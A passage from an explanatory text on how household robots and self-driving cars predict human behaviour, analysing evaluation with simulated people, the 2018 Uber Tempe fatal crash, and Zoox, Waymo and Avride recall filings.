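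The two earlier household systems show how much the choice of test can matter. The scores below combine the share of the robot's actions that were right with the share of useful actions it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Robot | Recorded routines | Scripted person | Reactive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |

Most of SLaTe-PRO's drop occurred with the scripted person, who never deliberately responds to the robot. Even a simple script can therefore expose a serious weakness that does not show up in recordings. STREAK performed poorly with the scripted person and was useless with the reactive one.

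Patel and Chernova give two reasons why recordings mislead. The first is that a robot's errors put the home into states it hasn't learned about, which leads to more errors. If the robot starts with an error rate of 10% and each error raises the rate by one percentage point, it will get everything wrong after 90 errors, which takes about 235 actions on average. In a recording, the home returns to its original course after every mistake, so errors never build up in this way. The calculation assumes that nothing lowers the error rate, but a real person might tidy up and the robot might learn from its mistakes.

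The second reason is that good help changes what people want to do. Someone who always makes scrambled eggs and toast because they are in a hurry might make an omelette if the robot took care of the toast. A robot designed around the recorded breakfast would then prepare for the wrong meal. Patel and Chernova prove that the best robot for the recorded goals can't do better than one that anticipates such changes, and will do worse if the new goals call for different help. Their simulated people can't adopt new goals, so their experiments don't measure the size of this effect.

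Only tests with real people can show whether a simulated person responds realistically, but neither household study put a physical robot in someone's home for weeks. As a partial remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people working with the current agent and retraining the human model on those recordings. Their human model had learned only from people playing with other people, so it had no examples of how someone adjusts to an AI cook. The recordings would gradually go out of date as the agent changed, so researchers would have to keep collecting them.

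## Robotaxis in traffic

People on public roads can react in ways that the designers of a simulation did not anticipate. When a self-driving car crashes or its operator recalls it, official documents sometimes record what the software predicted a person would do. These records contain much less detail than experimental data, but they show prediction errors outside the laboratory.

### The crash in Tempe

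On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 metres per second) with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct what the software had predicted.

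The software sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It predicted each object's path from a typical goal for its category and from its tracking history (the positions where it had already been detected). For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. Objects in the "other" category had no goal, and the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

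The woman was walking from the median, on the SUV's left, towards the SUV's lane on the right.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the previous two |
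| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and directly in its path |

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and stopping in time would have required harder braking than the designers allowed. The software then did not brake for one second, a delay that Uber had added to guard against false alarms and to let the operator take over. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

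### A missing goal and a discarded history

The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk. This was misspecification, like the windowsill missing from the office robot's list of goals. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had a little tracking history, but it still predicted that she would move along the left lane because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

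The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction, even without assigning her a goal. Uber also had good reason to expect jaywalkers. It trained its operators to watch for them, the operators said they encountered them routinely, and its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The other finding is that each time the woman's category changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't accumulate observations of her. In the office example, three steps towards the door raised the odds to 27 to 1, but a planner that started again after each step would never have got beyond 3 to 1.

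Her earlier positions were good evidence of where she was going, however the software classified her. She was about 3 metres from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, roughly 3 metres further on, judging from the road widths in the NTSB's report. Her speed was therefore about 1.8 metres per second. The lane was 4.1 metres wide, so a constant-velocity model would have predicted at 3.9 seconds that she would reach the SUV's lane in 2.3 seconds, which is 1.6 seconds before impact. The software recorded her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could still have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of her entering the left lane.

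A confidence estimate like the drone's would have needed the tracking history that Uber's software discarded. The software repeatedly predicted that the pedestrian would stay still, but she kept walking, so each new position contradicted the last forecast. A planner can detect this only if it compares the new position with the old forecast, and Uber's software had no old forecast for an object it considered new.

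After the crash, Uber made crossing away from a crosswalk a possible goal for pedestrians, and kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself. The old version also never classified her as a pedestrian, so the result doesn't show how much the changes to prediction contributed.

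Measures other than better prediction could also have prevented her death. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

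### A driver in Las Vegas who stopped

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, collided with a car in Las Vegas. Nobody was injured. According to the company's account, quoted by James (2025) in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep moving into its path, but the driver stopped.

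Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a prediction error that could occur when a robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph and another vehicle crept out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi could then plan its path around that predicted movement and be unable to respond in time when the driver stopped. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

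This seems to be a different kind of error from the one in Tempe. Drivers who edge out of a driveway often stop, and Zoox describes the prediction as too confident. This suggests that the software could represent stopping but gave it too low a probability. In the Boltzmann model, that is more like setting β too high than leaving a goal off the list.

An overconfident model can change the plan even when it correctly predicts the most likely outcome. Suppose that swerving avoids a collision only if the other driver continues, while braking hard avoids one either way. If the planner assigns a penalty of 100 to a collision, 5 to hard braking and 0 to swerving, then swerving is better only when the probability of the driver stopping is below 5%. The planner will swerve if its model puts this probability at 2% and brake if its model puts it at 20%, even though both models predict that the driver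 will probably continue.

Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph but did not explain why in its filing. One likely reason is that a faster car has less room to correct a mistake. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph.

Zoox also doesn't say in the filing how the new software differs from the old, only that the update addresses the issue. The update may have changed the predictions, made the planner more cautious about them, or both.

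### Recalls with other causes

Several later recalls also involved other road users, but the official filings attribute them to something other than predicting what people would do.

| Filing | What the vehicle could do | Cause in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, May 2025 | Move off from a stop with a person lying beside it | The software lost track of the person |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Pass a school bus before it had stopped signalling | A feature meant to avoid holding up buses |
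| Avride, August 2026 | Move into a lane without leaving enough room for another vehicle | Inaccurate sideways manoeuvres |

The fault described in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) occurs before prediction, because a planner can't forecast the movements of someone it no longer detects. The Tempe software had a related problem, but it kept detecting the woman and lost only the record of her earlier movements.

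The school bus case is closer to a prediction error. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), when a robotaxi was correctly waiting for a school bus, its software could determine that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle and make it drive on to clear the way. The software was accounting for the robotaxi's effect on others when the robotaxi should have stayed put regardless. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride writes that its software could execute inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". A similar phrase appears in the Las Vegas filing, but Avride's describes the car's own movements.

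Some crashes have no official explanation yet. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a January 2026 crash near a school in Santa Monica. A nine-year-old ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles, and a Waymo robotaxi travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The preliminary account doesn't cover what the robotaxi predicted or when it first detected the child. The stopped vehicles may have hidden the child until it was too late for any prediction to help.

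### Whether the forecast includes the robotaxi

A car merging into dense traffic can forecast other drivers' behaviour separately for each plan it is considering. The software in Uber's SUV in 2018 apparently did not do this. According to the NTSB's description, it based each forecast on the object's category, goal and earlier positions, not on the SUV's own plan. The software used these forecasts to adjust the SUV's plan.

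It is harder to tell what Zoox's software did. In the Las Vegas filing, the company describes a prediction followed by a plan based on it. That description fits a fixed forecast, but it also fits a planner that makes a new forecast for each plan it considers and then chooses one of the plans.

The filing describes the driver's movement but not the reason for it, so it is unclear whether a response model would have improved the prediction. If the driver stopped because the robotaxi was approaching, a forecast that ignored the robotaxi would have left out the cause. A response model might not have helped if the driver would have stopped anyway, for example to check for traffic.

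Waymo's school bus feature shows that a commercial robotaxi can take some account of how it affects others. The description in the filing could fit either software that predicts everyone's movements jointly with its own plan or a simple rule such as "move if you are blocking a bus".

### Updates during a drive and across a fleet

A robotaxi can change its predictions within a fraction of a second as it gets new measurements of someone's position. Uber's software continually made passive updates of this kind.

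Engineers can change the list of goals and the rules for predicting paths between software releases. After the Las Vegas collision, Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles and reproduced the problem in simulation. Two days later, it resumed service in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and the next day it had a software update ready for testing. One driver's unexpected stop had prompted the update, but by 17 April, nine days after the collision, Zoox had installed it on all 270 affected vehicles, including many that had never encountered such a driver.

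Fleet-wide changes can also take longer. Avride fixed its lane-changing problem with three releases between January and March 2026. The last reached all its vehicles on 27 April, about a month after release. A fourth release, which warns the operator on board of a possible collision, had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August. During a rollout, two cars from the same company may respond differently to the same situation.

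The advantage of this process over planners that update themselves is that an engineer who studies a crash can notice a missing hypothesis and add it, as Uber did with jaywalking. A planner that only infers low confidence still has no explanation for what the person is doing. But the engineer's update can't help during the encounter that exposed the mistake. It also applies to everyone the fleet meets, so a change that makes cars more prepared for drivers to stop could make them hesitate around drivers who intend to go.

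An operator can also restrict where its robotaxis drive without changing their software. Zoox did this when it kept its robotaxis off faster roads for a few days. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways entirely. Waymo did not yet have a remedy for the second recall, which covered robotaxis that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

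### Checking whether a fleet-wide fix worked

Waymo's school bus recall shows why an update still needs checking after it is installed. Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the regulator is examining how effective the fix was. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the new software.

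The incidents after the update show that it didn't eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Suppose a fleet has ten incidents a month for three months before an update and five a month for the following year. The update has halved the rate, yet 60 of the 90 incidents happened after it. A growing fleet or more careful reporting would make that share even larger. To judge the update, the regulator would need to compare the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update.

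### How people behave around robotaxis

In simulators and online games, people learned to take advantage of cars that always gave way. It is harder to tell whether they do this on real roads, and crash records provide only limited evidence.

According to the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash of March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had been involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber vehicle, 25 times from behind and 8 times from the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped vehicle.

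The high share of rear-end crashes might mean that the test vehicles' braking surprised the drivers behind them, but the record has no comparison group of human-driven cars on the same roads, and people also run into the back of ordinary cars. The Uber vehicles had someone in the driver's seat, so many drivers may not have realised that a computer was in control. Even if unexpected braking caused the crashes, the drivers behind would have been reacting to how the vehicle drove, and a human who braked the same way might have had the same crashes.

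Individual crashes are no easier to interpret. The NTSB could not determine whether the woman in Tempe failed to see the SUV, misjudged its speed, or assumed it would brake for her. It considered that the methamphetamine in her blood may have affected her decision to cross. Its report contains no evidence that she knew the vehicle was driving itself.

A better test would film the same crossings and junctions for weeks and compare how people behave in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars that approach at similar speeds and distances. If pedestrians accepted shorter gaps in front of robotaxis, the study would need to distinguish those who recognised the vehicle from those who only responded to its cautious driving. Repeating the observations after several months could show whether local people had learned how the robotaxis behave. Crash reports can't replace these observations because they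 leave out most people who step out in front of a robotaxi.

### What crash reports can't show

Crash reports can't show how often a model of human behaviour is right. Suppose one company's software wrongly predicts the path of one in 1,000 people who step into the road, and another's does so for one in 10,000. If the second company's cars meet ten times as many such people, both companies will have the same number of errors. Uber's operators often encountered jaywalkers, but the NTSB's report doesn't give the number of encounters or how often the software predicted the person's path correctly.

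An overall safety record isn't enough to answer this question either. Rivers cites Waymo's statement that its robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Good predictions may contribute to that figure, but so could lower speeds, sensors that cover every direction and the absence of drunk or tired drivers. A car that leaves large gaps can also avoid a collision after a wrong prediction, and the mistake won't appear in any crash report.

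A crash report also cannot establish what would have happened with another planner. Investigators can run different software on the same recorded scene, as Uber did, but the people in the recording do not respond to what the new software does. This may matter little in Tempe, since the woman looked towards the SUV only about a second before impact. It could matter a great deal in Las Vegas, where the driver might have stopped sooner or pulled out if the robotaxi had braked earlier or kept to its lane.
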